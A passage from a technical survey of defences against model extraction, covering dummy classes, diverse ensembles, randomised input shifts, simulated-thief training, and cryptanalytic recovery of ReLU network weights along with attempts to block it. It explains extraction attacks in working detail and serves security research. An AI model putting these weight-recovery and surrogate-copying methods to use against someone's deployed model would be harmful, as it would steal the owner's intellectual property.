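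The result depends on what the server does with the new class. If it returns the label "borderline", an attacker can find each of the two boundaries by binary search and take the line midway between them, so finding the original boundary takes only twice as many queries as before. If it reports every borderline case as a refusal, customers see a single boundary that has moved to 0.375. The surrogate copies the moved boundary, but the server refuses 6.25% of applicants whom the original model would have approved. If it uses a secret key to choose a label for each cell, customers see the patchwork of approvals and refusals again.

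In this example, the extra class lets the owner detect the zone quickly but doesn't hide anything by itself. Detection is faster because the model identifies borderline inputs in a single pass, so the server no longer has to test thousands of corner points.

Researchers have also used dummy classes against adversarial examples. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) explains that these defences add K dummy classes to a classifier with K classes, one for each real class. The model learns to assign ordinary images to their real class and altered ones to the matching dummy, which the server then maps back to the real class. Standard attacks stop when the model no longer predicts the real class, so they can count an image as a success even though the server still labels it correctly. Under the paper's attack, which takes the dummy classes into account, these defences are weaker than standard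 tests had suggested. A test of dummy classes against copying should likewise include an attacker who knows that they exist.

### Moving the boundary away from customers

If too many customers' inputs are near the decision boundary, the owner can try to move it. In *A new model stealing defense based on DNN retraining*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) propose a training method called Protecting Decision Boundaries (PDB) to do this. It adds a penalty on the input gradient, which measures how fast the model's loss changes as the input changes. It also assigns examples near the boundary, called transition samples, to a new class with its own output unit. After training, the server runs the model as usual, except that it flips the label in a small number of cases.

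A typical gradient penalty changes the training loss for an example x with true class y to

ℓ(f(x), y) + β · ‖∇ₓ ℓ(f(x), y)‖²,

where ∇ₓ ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and the owner chooses β. The penalty is large when a small change to a training example would sharply raise the loss, as happens when the example is close to the boundary. Training therefore pushes the boundary into the empty space between classes.

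Suppose a lender looks only at income, refuses everyone below 0.3, approves everyone above 0.7, and has no applicants in between. An ordinary model might put the boundary at 0.65, close to the approved group. The penalty would move it towards 0.5. If the lender then randomised answers within 0.1 of the boundary, no real applicant would be affected.

The argument for random perturbations is that a less smooth model is harder to copy. The penalty makes the model smoother near its training data, but it can also make the model steeper elsewhere. Suppose the score has to rise from −2 for the refused group, at an income of 0.3, to +2 for the approved group, at 0.7. A straight line between them has a slope of 10. If the penalty keeps the score flat within 0.15 of each group, the whole rise has to happen in the remaining 0.1, so the slope there is 40. The Lipschitz constant L is four times as large,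 although the model is flatter near the customers' incomes. We therefore can't predict from L alone how hard the model is to copy, because that also depends on where the attacker sends queries.

The flat regions should make copying easier for an attacker with realistic inputs. Any boundary between 0.3 and 0.7 reproduces the lender's decision for every real applicant, so the surrogate doesn't need to find the lender's exact boundary. A classic result for the perceptron, an early algorithm for training linear classifiers, shows a similar effect. If all examples lie within a distance R of the origin, and some boundary through the origin separates the classes with a gap of at least γ on each side, the perceptron makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes before it classifies every example correctly. Doubling the gap cuts this limit to a quarter. Tests on adversarially trained victims also mostly suggest that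 a wider gap makes copying easier.

PDB's extra class and flipped labels are meant to counter attacks that probe the gap. Zhang and colleagues report in the abstract that the method surpasses leading defences, but they give no scores there. They designed it against attackers who approximate the boundary with queries that resemble ordinary inputs, so detectors of unusual queries miss them. The hardest test would be an attacker who has such inputs and never queries the gap.

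Increasing the distance between a customer's input and the decision boundary does little by itself against an attacker who uses binary search, because doubling the distance adds only one query to each search. It does more against an attacker who moves queries in small fixed steps, because doubling the distance doubles the number of queries needed.

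## Does it help to perturb the regions far from the training data?

An attacker who has inputs like the customers' can ignore the gaps between classes, but many attackers have no such inputs. For example, a company that sells a classifier of medical scans keeps its scans private, so an attacker may have to query it with public photographs, generated images or random noise. Honest customers rarely send such out-of-distribution queries, so the owner could degrade the answers to them and customers would hardly notice. Several defences published between 2021 and 2024 build this behaviour into the model.

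This defense works only if attackers have to rely on unusual inputs and if wrong answers to those inputs make the copy worse on ordinary inputs, which are the only ones attackers care about.

### What a thief learns from irrelevant inputs

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) uses a simple example to show why an attacker can learn the real task from irrelevant inputs. A classifier separates two classes with the line y = αx, and real inputs have x between 20 and 80. Two points on the line are enough to find α, and they can lie anywhere, because the same line continues outside that range.

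Now the owner replaces the line with a different one below 20 and another above 80. An attacker who doesn't know where the real inputs lie has to estimate five parameters instead of one, which takes at least six points. With two different lines on each side, the attacker has to estimate nine parameters and needs ten points. The number of extra points grows only in proportion to the number of added pieces, and an attacker who knows that real inputs lie between 20 and 80 still needs just two points.

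Shafran and colleagues also tried this on real classifiers by attaching a fake model to the victim. The server returned the victim's answer when the victim's confidence in it was above a threshold, and otherwise returned the fake model's. The fake model worked much like the secret grid, but on internal representations. It assigned a fixed random class to each region and converted that class into a plausible list of probabilities.

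The victim models classified CIFAR-10 photographs and sentence pairs from MNLI, a dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another. The defense most affected attackers with little real data, reducing the accuracy of their copies to about that of an attacker who sent no out-of-distribution queries, or lower. The effect was weaker on MNLI when the queries were Wikipedia sentences or strings of real words, since these resemble the real data.

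Shafran and colleagues made the fake answers in this test vary about as smoothly as the real ones. The copies got worse because the answers were misleading. Giving misleading answers far from the training data can therefore make copies worse without making the model less smooth, so the success of such a defence is weak evidence that roughness itself protects a model.

### An ensemble trained to disagree

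The Ensemble of Diverse Models (EDM) is the defence that comes closest to testing roughness. In *Protecting DNNs from Theft Using an Ensemble of Diverse Models*, Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2021) noticed that existing attacks assume the victim model's outputs change continuously with the input, and they designed EDM to break that assumption.

The owner trains five networks together on the same task. The loss has two parts:

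average of ℓ(fᵢ(x), y) + λ · log Σ exp(cos(fₐ(z), f_b(z))).

The first part is the ordinary training loss, averaged over the five networks and the real examples x. In the second part, z is an image from an unrelated auxiliary dataset, the sum is over every pair of networks a and b, and cos is the cosine of the angle between their lists of probabilities. The cosine is 1 if two networks give identical answers. If there are ten classes and each network gives a different class a probability of 0.91, the cosine is about 0.02. Five networks make ten pairs, so the logarithm falls from 3.3 when they all agree to 2.3 when they disagree completely. Two-class models like the lender's leave less room for disagreement, because five networks can't each favor a different class.

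When a query arrives, a secret function chooses one of five networks to answer it. Kariyappa and colleagues built this function from a small network trained on an unrelated secret task, such as reading house numbers. The small network's predicted class and confidence give one of 20 values, and this value determines which of the five networks answers. Small rotations or changes of contrast usually don't change the value. With an ordinary cryptographic hash, changing a single pixel would change the hash, so an attacker could collect all five networks' answers to almost the same image.

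The five networks agree near customers' inputs, so it hardly matters which one the secret function selects there. The output jumps whenever the function switches networks far from those inputs.

The attacker in the main test sent 50,000 images from another public dataset and trained a copy with the victim's architecture on the returned probabilities. They queried the digit classifier with pictures of clothing, for example, and the flower classifier with pictures of rooms. Kariyappa and colleagues also tried an attacker who sent five randomly altered versions of every image and averaged the answers:

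| Victim's task | Copy of undefended model | Copy of EDM | Copy of EDM, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 90.18% | 51.34% | 72.00% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 34.76% | 15.28% | 15.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.39% | 68.50% | 63.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.04% | 41.16% | 50.98% |
| 17 types of flower | 69.85% | 30.15% | 54.78% |

EDM barely lowered the accuracy of the owner's model. The largest drop was on CIFAR-10, from 94.83% to 94.35%. However, by averaging predictions over altered images, an attacker could recover about half of the clone's lost accuracy on digits, 62% on flowers and 83% on CIFAR-100, using five times as many queries. Averaging didn't help on clothing or CIFAR-10, where altering the images may have hurt the networks' predictions more than averaging helped.

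Kariyappa and colleagues also tested the secret switching with five networks trained without the second part of the loss, which teaches them to disagree. A copy of this ensemble reached 84.25% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 85.39% for a copy of a single undefended model. The switching reduced the copy's accuracy by less than five points on every task except flowers. Switching between good models without that training therefore gives little protection, which is a problem for designs like the one in NXP's ensemble patent.

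EDM also did little against Jacobian-based dataset augmentation (JBDA), an attack that starts with a few real images like the victim's training data and repeatedly alters them to change the copy's prediction. On clothing images, the copy's accuracy was 73.28% without the defence and 72.34% with it. Under a variant of the attack, the copy of the defended model was slightly more accurate than the copy of the undefended one.

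A later test suggests that the choice of unrelated images matters a great deal. In *Isolation and Induction*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2023) attacked an EDM digit classifier with pictures of handwritten letters instead of clothing. The copy reached 98.90%, compared with 99.39% for the undefended model. They used a larger network than Kariyappa and colleagues did, so the choice of images may not explain the whole difference. Still, letters are made of the same strokes as digits, so five networks that classify digits correctly may be unable to give very different predictions for letters.

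### Random shifts to the input

In a data-free attack, the attacker has no images and trains a generator to produce inputs on which the victim and the copy disagree. The attacker then trains the copy on the victim's answers to those inputs. To improve the generator, the attacker needs to know how the disagreement changes when an input changes slightly. They can't see inside the victim, so they query two nearby inputs and divide the difference in disagreement by the distance between the inputs.

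MeCo, introduced in *Defending against Data-Free Model Extraction by Distributionally Robust Defensive Training* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2023), interferes with this measurement by using a small network h to shift every query before it reaches the victim model T. The server returns T(x + h(x, ε)), where ε is random noise drawn again for each query. Suppose the two nearby inputs are 0.001 apart, the true slope is 1, and the shifts add an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each output. The outputs should differ by 0.001, but the error in that difference has a standard deviation of 0.014. Dividing by 0.001 gives the attacker a slope estimate of 1 plus or minus 14.

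The training has to stop these shifts from hurting customers. The owner chooses the weights of T and h to

minimise the largest average of ℓ(T(x + h(x, ε)), y) over distributions μ close to the training data,

while limiting how much the shift changes the probabilities. This is distributionally robust optimisation, which means preparing for the worst plausible version of the customers' data instead of the exact training set. In practice, each training step moves a batch of images a short way in the direction that raises the loss, adds a term that stops them from bunching together, applies the random shift and then trains both networks on the result. Leaving out this preparation lowered the victim's accuracy by more than five points.

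Training with this objective holds the answers steady near the real data and leaves them uncontrolled elsewhere, so the protection against attackers is a side effect. The advantage is that the owner doesn't have to guess what unusual queries will look like, as EDM's auxiliary dataset requires. Wang et al. (2024), in *Training a Secure Model Against Data-Free Model Extraction*, later trained for bad answers directly. Their method perturbs the victim's weights and trains the perturbation to have a large effect on simulated out-of-distribution inputs and a small one on the training data.

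MeCo's main tests used victims with 34 layers and attackers who trained an 18-layer copy. DFME and MAZE are data-free attacks that use the victim's probabilities, while DFMS-HL needs only labels and gets its generator from unrelated images:

| Victim's task | Attack | Queries | Copy of undefended model | Copy of MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DFME | 20 million | 87.36% | 51.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | MAZE | 20 million | 45.17% | 21.89% |
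| CIFAR-10 | DFMS-HL | 8 million | 84.67% | 76.86% |
| CIFAR-100 | DFME | 200 million | 58.72% | 29.57% |
| CIFAR-100 | DFMS-HL | 10 million | 72.57% | 59.30% |

The defence lowered the victim's accuracy from 94.91% to 94.17% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.71% to 75.36% on CIFAR-100. Against DFME, it lowered the copy's accuracy by 36 points. But an attacker can choose the attack, and the best CIFAR-10 copy in the table has 87.36% accuracy without the defence and 76.86% with it, a loss of about 10 points. The label-only attack also used fewer than half as many queries as DFME.

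MeCo draws new noise for each query, so an attacker can repeat a query and average the answers. The average is the victim's output blurred over many small shifts, which may well be smoother than the victim itself. Wang, Shen and colleagues tested two attackers who knew about the defence, but neither repeated a query to average out the noise. One added random shifts of their own and got a much worse copy, at 25.79%. The other kept only the labels from DFME's queries and reached 41.23%.

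The protection also weakens as queries get closer to the training data. Wang, Shen and colleagues found this when they tested attackers who had real images. The objective implies the same result, because training suppresses the effect of the shift near the training data.

Reported results for data-free attacks may also overstate how well the attacks work. The copy's accuracy rises and falls during the attack as the generator's output changes. According to *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025), an attacker can't tell which version is best without data like the victim's.

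### Training against a simulated thief

Guo and colleagues' method, Isolation and Induction, puts the whole defence into the weights, so it needs no extra network or random draw when a query arrives. Of these designs, it runs most like the secret-grid recipe, though its perturbations aren't random. During training, the owner keeps a simulated copy and adds two terms to the ordinary loss.

The isolation term compares the direction in which the simulated copy would learn from a real example's true label with the direction in which it would learn from the victim's probabilities. Training makes these directions differ as much as possible. Suppose there are three classes, the first is correct, and the copy gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Learning from the true label would raise the first probability towards 1. If the victim returns 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05, its top class is still correct,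 but a copy trained on those numbers becomes less confident in the first class and more confident in the second.

The induction term trains the victim to match the simulated copy's current outputs on unrelated images from an auxiliary dataset. For example, if a thief's copy gives every class a probability of 10% on such an image, it learns nothing from a victim that does the same.

These terms can conflict with the ordinary loss. When two of them would change the weights in conflicting directions, the training procedure removes the conflicting part of one change before applying it.

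Guo and colleagues tested 18-layer victims with 50,000 queries from public datasets:

| Victim's task | Victim, undefended | Victim, defended | Copy of undefended model | Copy of defended model, from probabilities | Copy of defended model, from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.46% | 99.40% | 99.39% | 89.02% | 95.90% |
| Clothing | 93.89% | 93.36% | 71.58% | 20.12% | 10.82% |
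| CIFAR-10 | 94.71% | 94.32% | 79.55% | 69.54% | 60.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.63% | 75.50% | 50.89% | 9.71% | 22.01% |

The most striking result is the copy's drop to 9.71% on CIFAR-100, but an attacker who discards the probabilities and trains only on the top class gets 22.01%. Doing the same on digits raises the copy from 89.02% to 95.90%. Probabilities normally help an attacker, but here they hurt on two of the four tasks. This fits the three-class example, where the label was right and only the probabilities were misleading.

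Guo and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 victims with one term at a time. The isolation term alone lowered the copy's accuracy from 79.55% to 75.21%. The induction term, which relies on attackers sending unusual inputs, lowered it only to 78.35%. Both together lowered it to 69.54%. Spoiling the answers to unrelated images, at least in this way, doesn't seem to have been enough by itself.

The defence did little against JBDA, which Guo and colleagues seeded with 150 real training images. The copy of the clothing model reached 70.81% accuracy with the defence and 71.09% without it. They found the same weakness in EDM and in an earlier defence that detects unusual queries, and attribute it to the seeds, which keep the attack's queries close to the real data. JBDA was weak on CIFAR-10, though, where its copies stayed near 26% even without a defence.

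### Deciding which queries are unusual

The owner can also measure how far an input is from the training data, rather than rely on a model to learn this from auxiliary images. *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (Wen, Wang and Huang, 2026) does this for networks that classify graphs, such as molecules drawn as atoms and bonds. The method freezes the victim's weights and learns a small perturbation to add at each layer. A gate applies the perturbation when the graph's structural signature, computed from features such as how many connections each node has, is far from those of the training graphs. On MUTAG, a dataset of molecules, the copy's accuracy fell from 76.5% to 60.3% and the victim's from 94.5% to 93.2%. When the attacker trained a generator to imitate the structure of real graphs, the copy's accuracy was still only 61.5%.

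*QUEEN*, the answer-time counterpart, perturbs the answers to queries far from their class's centre. It also tracks queries near the centres, because a thief learns most from typical examples. Each of these queries covers a small disc, and a query at the exact centre counts about 3.4 times as much as one at the edge. When the discs cover more than a set share of a class's region, the server starts returning false answers there too.

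These answers are meant to reverse the thief's training. Each training update is proportional to the gap between the copy's probability and the one it receives. If the owner expects the copy to output 0.6 where the victim outputs 0.9, the server returns 2 × 0.6 − 0.9 = 0.3, which pushes the copy's probability down as strongly as the true answer would have pushed it up. The owner estimates the copy's output by training stand-in models on parts of the training data.

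On CIFAR-10, an attacker who trained a copy directly on the server's answers got 10% accuracy, which is no better than guessing. Training on the labels alone gave 81.17%, and a lookup attack like the one in the ModelGuard tests gave 84.24%, compared with 87.42% for a copy of the undefended model. The defense lowered the best copy's accuracy by 3.2 points, but it also lowered the server's own accuracy by 2.7 points, from 92.74% to 90.01%.

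### An attacker with a little real data

None of these defences can stop an attacker whose queries look like the customers'. Shafran and colleagues argue that this is the attacker who matters, because the success of extraction depends mostly on having such data. They gave attackers part of the victim's own training set and no other queries. With 10% of it, a copy reached 79.21% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with the victim's 95.54%, and 77.85% on MNLI, compared with 83.64%. With half of it, the copies reached 92.09% and 81.94%.

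Adding out-of-distribution queries helped attackers who had almost no training data. For an attacker who already held half of the CIFAR-10 training data, these queries added at most 1.4 points, so perturbing the answers to them would do little to hinder this attacker.

To test what the victim contributes in this situation, Shafran and colleagues then trained three copies on the same images, one with the victim's probabilities, one with its labels alone, and one with the true labels that came with the dataset. The three copies were almost equally accurate and learned at about the same speed, so a person paid to label the images would have done as well as the victim.

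If this is right, extraction is often not worth the money. Shafran and colleagues estimate that commercial services would charge $2,000 to $2,400 to label all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images. A data-free attack with 20 million queries would have to cost less than $0.00012 per query to be cheaper. At one cent per query it would cost $200,000. An attacker with 3,000 suitable images could pay up to 80 cents per query without spending more than $2,400.

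Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is weaker where labels are expensive, as they are for medical images. An attacker with many unlabelled scans and no radiologist would gain a lot from using the victim model as a cheap source of labels. The semi-supervised attack of Jagielski and colleagues suits this case well, because it trained on unlabelled CIFAR-10 images and needed the victim's answers to only 250 of them. Shafran and colleagues also found that probabilities still helped attackers who had little real data and sent very different queries.

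The graph defence offers some evidence on the other side. When Wen and colleagues let 10% of the private MUTAG data leak into the attacker's queries, the copy of the defended model improved only from 60.3% to 63.6%, while the copy of an undefended one reached 81.7%. But MUTAG has just 188 molecules, so fewer than 20 were leaked. The attacker also trained on both the spoiled answers and the good ones. A more careful attacker might use the leaked examples to work out which answers to discard, or to choose the best version of the copy.

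How much data an attacker needs therefore depends on the method. The 150 seed images in the JBDA attacks were far too few for CIFAR-10, whereas 250 labels sufficed for an attacker who also had a large unlabelled collection. This attacker lacked labels, which an honest service supplies to every customer.

### A defence without the assumption

Cheng and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They argue that the out-of-distribution assumption has become unreliable, partly because owners now train models on very diverse data. When the training data is more varied, fewer inputs lie far from all of it, so a defence that acts only on unusual queries has fewer to act on.

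Their method, MISLEADER, therefore doesn't use a set of unrelated images. It trains the served model against a simulated thief, which is a bilevel problem like the one Mori and colleagues posed. The owner doesn't know what queries the thief will send, so the simulation uses transformed training images instead. Cheng and colleagues use the same approximation whether or not the thief has data.

MISLEADER's server averages the outputs of several networks trained in this way and returns the average to everyone. In EDM, by contrast, Kariyappa and colleagues wanted to stop attackers from obtaining the average of their five networks, because an average of continuous functions is continuous and so easier to copy. MISLEADER's protection therefore has to come from the answers its networks learned to give rather than from jumps between networks.

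Simulating a thief also doesn't remove the limit that Mori and colleagues proved, which ties the copy's error to the change that customers accept. MISLEADER can exceed this limit only when the thief's queries differ from real inputs, as the transformed images do, or when the thief has few queries or an unsuitable network. It therefore still relies on a milder form of the assumption that the thief's queries differ from real inputs.

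Cheng and colleagues report that MISLEADER preserves the served model's usefulness and makes it harder to extract, based on tests against data-free attacks and attacks that use a public surrogate dataset. In one comparison, the figures for the undefended model and for EDM are identical to those Kariyappa and colleagues published in 2021, so they probably don't come from new runs under the same conditions as MISLEADER's. The tests also leave out a thief who has a few thousand unlabelled images from the victim's own field and pays for a few hundred answers, which is the case where dropping the assumption should matter most.

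## Can training stop an attacker from recovering the exact weights?

The defences described so far try to degrade a surrogate that the attacker trains. An attacker can also calculate the victim's weights directly from precise numerical outputs, as in the attack on the lender's model. A ReLU network computes a function made of many linear pieces, and the attacker can work out the weights from the places where the pieces meet. Any perturbation that an owner trains into such a network adds or moves these places.

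### A network with two neurons

A ReLU neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, sums the results and adds a constant. If the total is positive, the neuron is on and outputs the total. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. The network is therefore linear wherever no neuron switches, and its slope changes abruptly where one does. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) uses the term linear region for an area with one fixed pattern of on and off neurons.

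Suppose the lender replaces the original formula with a network of two neurons:

s = 3·ReLU(2·income − debt − 0.5) − 2·ReLU(2·debt − income − 0.2).

Call the first neuron A and the second B. If debt is 0.5 and income rises from 0 to 1, the score has two kinks:

| Income | Neurons that are on | Slope in income | Slope in debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | B | 2 | −4 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | A and B | 8 | −7 |
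| 0.8 to 1 | A | 6 | −3 |

An attacker can measure each slope from two nearby queries, as in the data-free attacks. At an income of 0.5, the slope in income changes by 6 and the slope in debt by −3. Neuron B is on at both sides of the kink, so these changes come from neuron A alone. Their ratio, 6 to −3, is the ratio of A's income weight to its debt weight, 2 to −1.

The kink's position then gives the constant. A's total must be zero at the kink, where income and debt are both 0.5, so the attacker can write A as income − 0.5·debt − 0.25. This is exactly half of the true formula, and the attacker can compensate by doubling the weight that follows the neuron.

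The jump doesn't show which side of the kink a neuron is active on, so the signs of each neuron's weights could all be reversed. With two neurons there are four combinations, and only one matches the lender's answers at other inputs.

### Scaling the attack up

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) used this principle in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* to copy a network with 128 hidden neurons and about 100,000 weights, trained on handwritten digits. They needed about 3 million queries and less than an hour. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003. A network with a quarter as many weights took about 600,000 queries, so the number of queries grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights, at 24 to 30 queries per weight.

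In a network with several hidden layers, a kink can come from any hidden layer. The attack starts with the first layer because measurements of the same first-layer neuron at different kinks match, while measurements of deeper neurons mostly don't. Once the attacker has the first layer, they can calculate its output for any input and treat the rest as a smaller network.

Errors build up from layer to layer, and for several years practical attacks stalled after about three layers. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) found that one reason was that attacks were mistaking some kinks from deeper layers for kinks of the layer under attack. After filtering these out and fixing other problems, they recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each. The copy's output was within 0.04% of the original's on 73% of the input space.

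These networks are still small. The attacks also usually require the network's raw output in 64-bit precision and an attacker who can send any input. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that earlier attacks of this kind don't apply to its larger convolutional networks, which calculate in 16-bit precision.

Earlier attackers had to know the number of layers and neurons, but Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) recovered these along with the weights in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*. Their method guesses a layer's width and checks the measurements for signs that the guess is wrong.

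Carlini and colleagues also believed that any activation function without straight pieces would stop their attack. Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026) have since extended the approach to smooth functions such as the sigmoid in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*. According to a talk announcement from Nanyang Technological University (2025), this attack requires the function to become nearly straight outside a narrow zone. The sine never does, so the sine units in NXP's patent might resist this attack.

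### Adding kinks that the model doesn't need

Chabanne, Despiegel and Guiga (2020), in *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models*, proposed hiding the real kinks among false ones. The owner inserts a small network between two layers of the finished model and trains it to pass its input on almost unchanged.

A step that does almost nothing to a value u can still add a kink. The expression ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) always equals u. Its two neurons switch at zero, but their kinks cancel, so an attacker finds no kink there. If the owner changes the expression to 1.1·ReLU(u) − 0.9·ReLU(−u), an input of 0.5 becomes 0.55 and one of −0.5 becomes −0.45. The slope now changes from 0.9 to 1.1 at zero, so the attacker finds a kink that the original model doesn't have.

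A network trained to copy its input exactly would probably avoid making visible kinks. For example, it could add 10 to every value, apply a ReLU, and subtract 10, so that the neuron switches only at −10, far from any value that occurs. To prevent this, Chabanne and colleagues add random noise, drawn once, to the training targets and limit the constants that the inserted network can use. The network can't learn the noise as a simple shift, so it has to bend the function. Like the secret-grid recipe, this method trains a random perturbation into the weights, but its purpose is to add kinks, not to change the answers.

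Chabanne and colleagues tested the idea on LeNet, a small convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits. Each inserted network had four convolutional layers and processed 256 values from the victim's second convolutional layer. They tried 12 versions on two variants of LeNet, with original accuracies of 98.78% and 99.11%. Accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the original in ten of the 12 and fell to 96.64% in the worst.

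The researchers tested the protection with adversarial examples, not a weight-recovery attack. They made the examples for the original model from 200 images and counted how many no longer fooled each protected version. The share was between 12% and 39%, and it was highest for the two versions that lost the most accuracy. This is evidence that the inserted layers moved the boundaries between classes, but we can learn little from it about how many more queries an attacker would need to recover the weights.

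By a rough count, the increase would probably be moderate. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker needs well over N·ln N kinks to find each of N neurons at least twice. If the inserted layers keep their 16 by 16 shape, they contain about 1,800 neurons. Adding them to a network of 1,000 neurons raises N·ln N from about 6,900 to 22,200, a factor of a little over three.

The extra depth may have been the stronger obstacle in 2020, when attacks could not get past a few layers. It is a smaller obstacle now, at least for fully connected networks, and the owner can't rely on the attacker not knowing about the added layers. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) studies the same problem for convolutional networks, the type Chabanne and colleagues used.

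Chabanne and colleagues also suggest switching between inserted networks from one query to the next. Two nearby queries could then go to different versions, which would disturb the slope measurements, as MeCo's random shifts do. An attacker could respond by repeating each query until they have seen every version's answer, then matching up the answers that change smoothly between neighbouring inputs.

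### Making the neurons alike

Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, took nearly the opposite approach and trained the neurons in a layer to resemble each other. If two neurons switch on at the same place, the jump in slope combines the weights of both, and the attacker can't assign it to either.

The owner adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

ordinary loss + λ · Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²,

where wᵢ and wⱼ are the weights of two neurons in the same layer and the sum runs over the chosen pairs. For the lender's neurons A and B, with weights (2, −1) and (−1, 2), the squared distance is 9 + 9 = 18. Training lowers it by moving the two sets of weights together. Kurian and Aysu argue that protecting the first layer is enough, because the attacker needs its output to recover the second.

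The experiments used fully connected networks with two to eight hidden layers of 8 to 128 neurons. Some were trained on random data and seven on handwritten digits. The earlier attack recovered the unprotected networks in between 14 minutes and four hours, but did not recover the protected ones within 48 hours. Accuracy on the digits changed by between −0.92 and +0.83 percentage points. The digit classifiers were only 70% to 91% accurate before protection, so the results don't show how much accuracy a model as accurate as LeNet would lose from the penalty.

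The argument does not hold when the neurons are identical. Suppose the lender's neuron B had the same weights and constant as A. If z is the total both neurons compute, the score would be 3·ReLU(z) − 2·ReLU(z) = ReLU(z). The combined jump would still have the correct ratio of weights, and the attacker could replace both neurons with one without changing any answer.

Neurons that are similar but not identical could mislead an attacker. If B has weights 2.02 and −0.98 and the same constant as A, then at a debt of 0.5, A switches on at an income of 0.5 and B at about 0.49. A measurement that spans both kinks gives a combined jump of 3·(2, −1) − 2·(2.02, −0.98) = (1.96, −1.04), and its ratio of −0.53 fits neither A (−0.50) nor B (−0.49). But the kinks are 0.01 apart, and an attacker with precise outputs can measure slopes over a distance of 0.00001, which crosses only one kink and gives the correct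 ratio.

Kurian and Aysu estimated the attacker's chance of success as the probability that a random input falls between two neurons' kinks. For one protected network, this probability fell from 0.74 to 0.0017. But the attacker searches for kinks and needs only a gap wider than the measuring distance, so this probability isn't the relevant measure. Kurian and Aysu say that their defence doesn't improve theoretical security and that the attack's complexity still grows only polynomially with network size.

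### How an adapted attack got through

In November 2026, Wu, Liu and colleagues showed in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* that the protected networks' first-layer weights had been recoverable all along. They checked about 1.6 million small measurements around kinks in six of Kurian and Aysu's networks. None crossed the kinks of two first-layer neurons at once when the measuring distance was about 0.00003 or less, but about 1% did at 0.001.

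The old attack had failed at a later step, when it sorted its measurements by neuron. Its rule could match two measurements if about ten of their 784 weights agreed, even if the others were quite different. This worked on ordinary networks, but in protected ones it mixed up measurements from every neuron in the layer. Wu and colleagues replaced the rule with one that compares all the available weights and the constant.

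With no other change to the target networks, the attack went from recovering the weights of 0% of first-layer neurons to recovering those of 100% in all six networks. The largest relative error was about 0.0000002. The networks classified handwritten digits and had two, three or eight hidden layers of 8 to 64 neurons.

Wu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defence and the network's architecture, can send any input and sees the raw numerical output. They exclude rate limits, monitoring and perturbed outputs. They recovered the weights only up to scale and sign, and did not report a complete copy of any protected network. The missing signs could matter. Kurian and Aysu point out that earlier attacks had trouble finding the signs of neurons that resemble others. Those attacks could try every combination of signs only when there were about ten or fewer uncertain neurons. Similarity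 between neurons might therefore still offer some protection against recovering the signs, but Wu and colleagues didn't test this.

Kurian and Aysu don't appear to have published a reply as of early December 2026. The 48-hour test now looks like evidence about one program's sorting rule. The attacker didn't adjust for the defence, a weakness shared by the tests of MAD and ModelGuard-W against plain training.

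### Does roughness hide the weights?

This kind of attacker takes measurements at kinks, where a neuron switches on or off. A neuron that never switches within the inputs the attacker can send shows no kink, but it is linear over those inputs, so the attacker doesn't need its separate weights. Training random offsets into a ReLU network requires neurons that do switch within those inputs, and each of these exposes its own weights. The attacker has more neurons to recover, but each is no harder to recover than before.

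At 24 to 30 queries per weight, an attacker would need roughly ten times as many queries if the owner added enough neurons to make the network ten times larger, but the server would also do about ten times as much arithmetic for every customer.

Roughness could hide the weights if the kinks were so close together that the attacker couldn't take a clean measurement between them. With 64-bit outputs, the kinks would have to be less than about 0.00001 apart, which means more than about 100,000 of them along a line of length 1. With lower-precision outputs, they could be farther apart.

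*Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, an MIT student report by Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, tests rounding without added roughness. Rounding outputs to 32 bits stopped the original attack on all nine small networks tested and changed the answers by only about one part in ten billion. The students then adapted the attack to measure slopes over longer distances, where rounding matters less. On six networks with one hidden layer, the adapted attack succeeded every time at 20 bits but only once at 16 bits. They counted a copy as a success if its average error was less than half the average size of the output, which is a loose standard.

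Measuring over a longer distance only works if the function is straight over that distance. Suppose the score has a slope of 2 and the service rounds the score to two decimal places. The measured slope can be off by about 0.01 divided by the distance, so over a straight stretch of 0.5 the error can be about 0.02, or 1%. Now suppose the owner trains in a small ripple that switches the slope between 1 and 3 every 0.01. The ripple shifts the score by at most 0.01, but it makes each straight stretch so short that the error can reach 1, half the jump the attacker is trying to measure.

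Roughness and rounding together might therefore protect the weights even though neither does alone, but nobody seems to have tested the combination. An attacker could respond by searching for the exact inputs at which the rounded score changes, because two of these within one straight stretch give its slope almost exactly. The owner would then have to round more coarsely, which would give customers less precise scores. Attacks that recover weights from hard labels don't use precise scores, so rounding alone wouldn't stop them.

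## What do honest users lose?

Rounding a model's scores coarsely enough to hide its weights makes the scores less useful to customers, and every other perturbation also reduces their usefulness somewhat. Some customers get a different decision. Many more may get the same decision with a misleading probability, and accuracy figures don't measure this loss.

### Changed decisions

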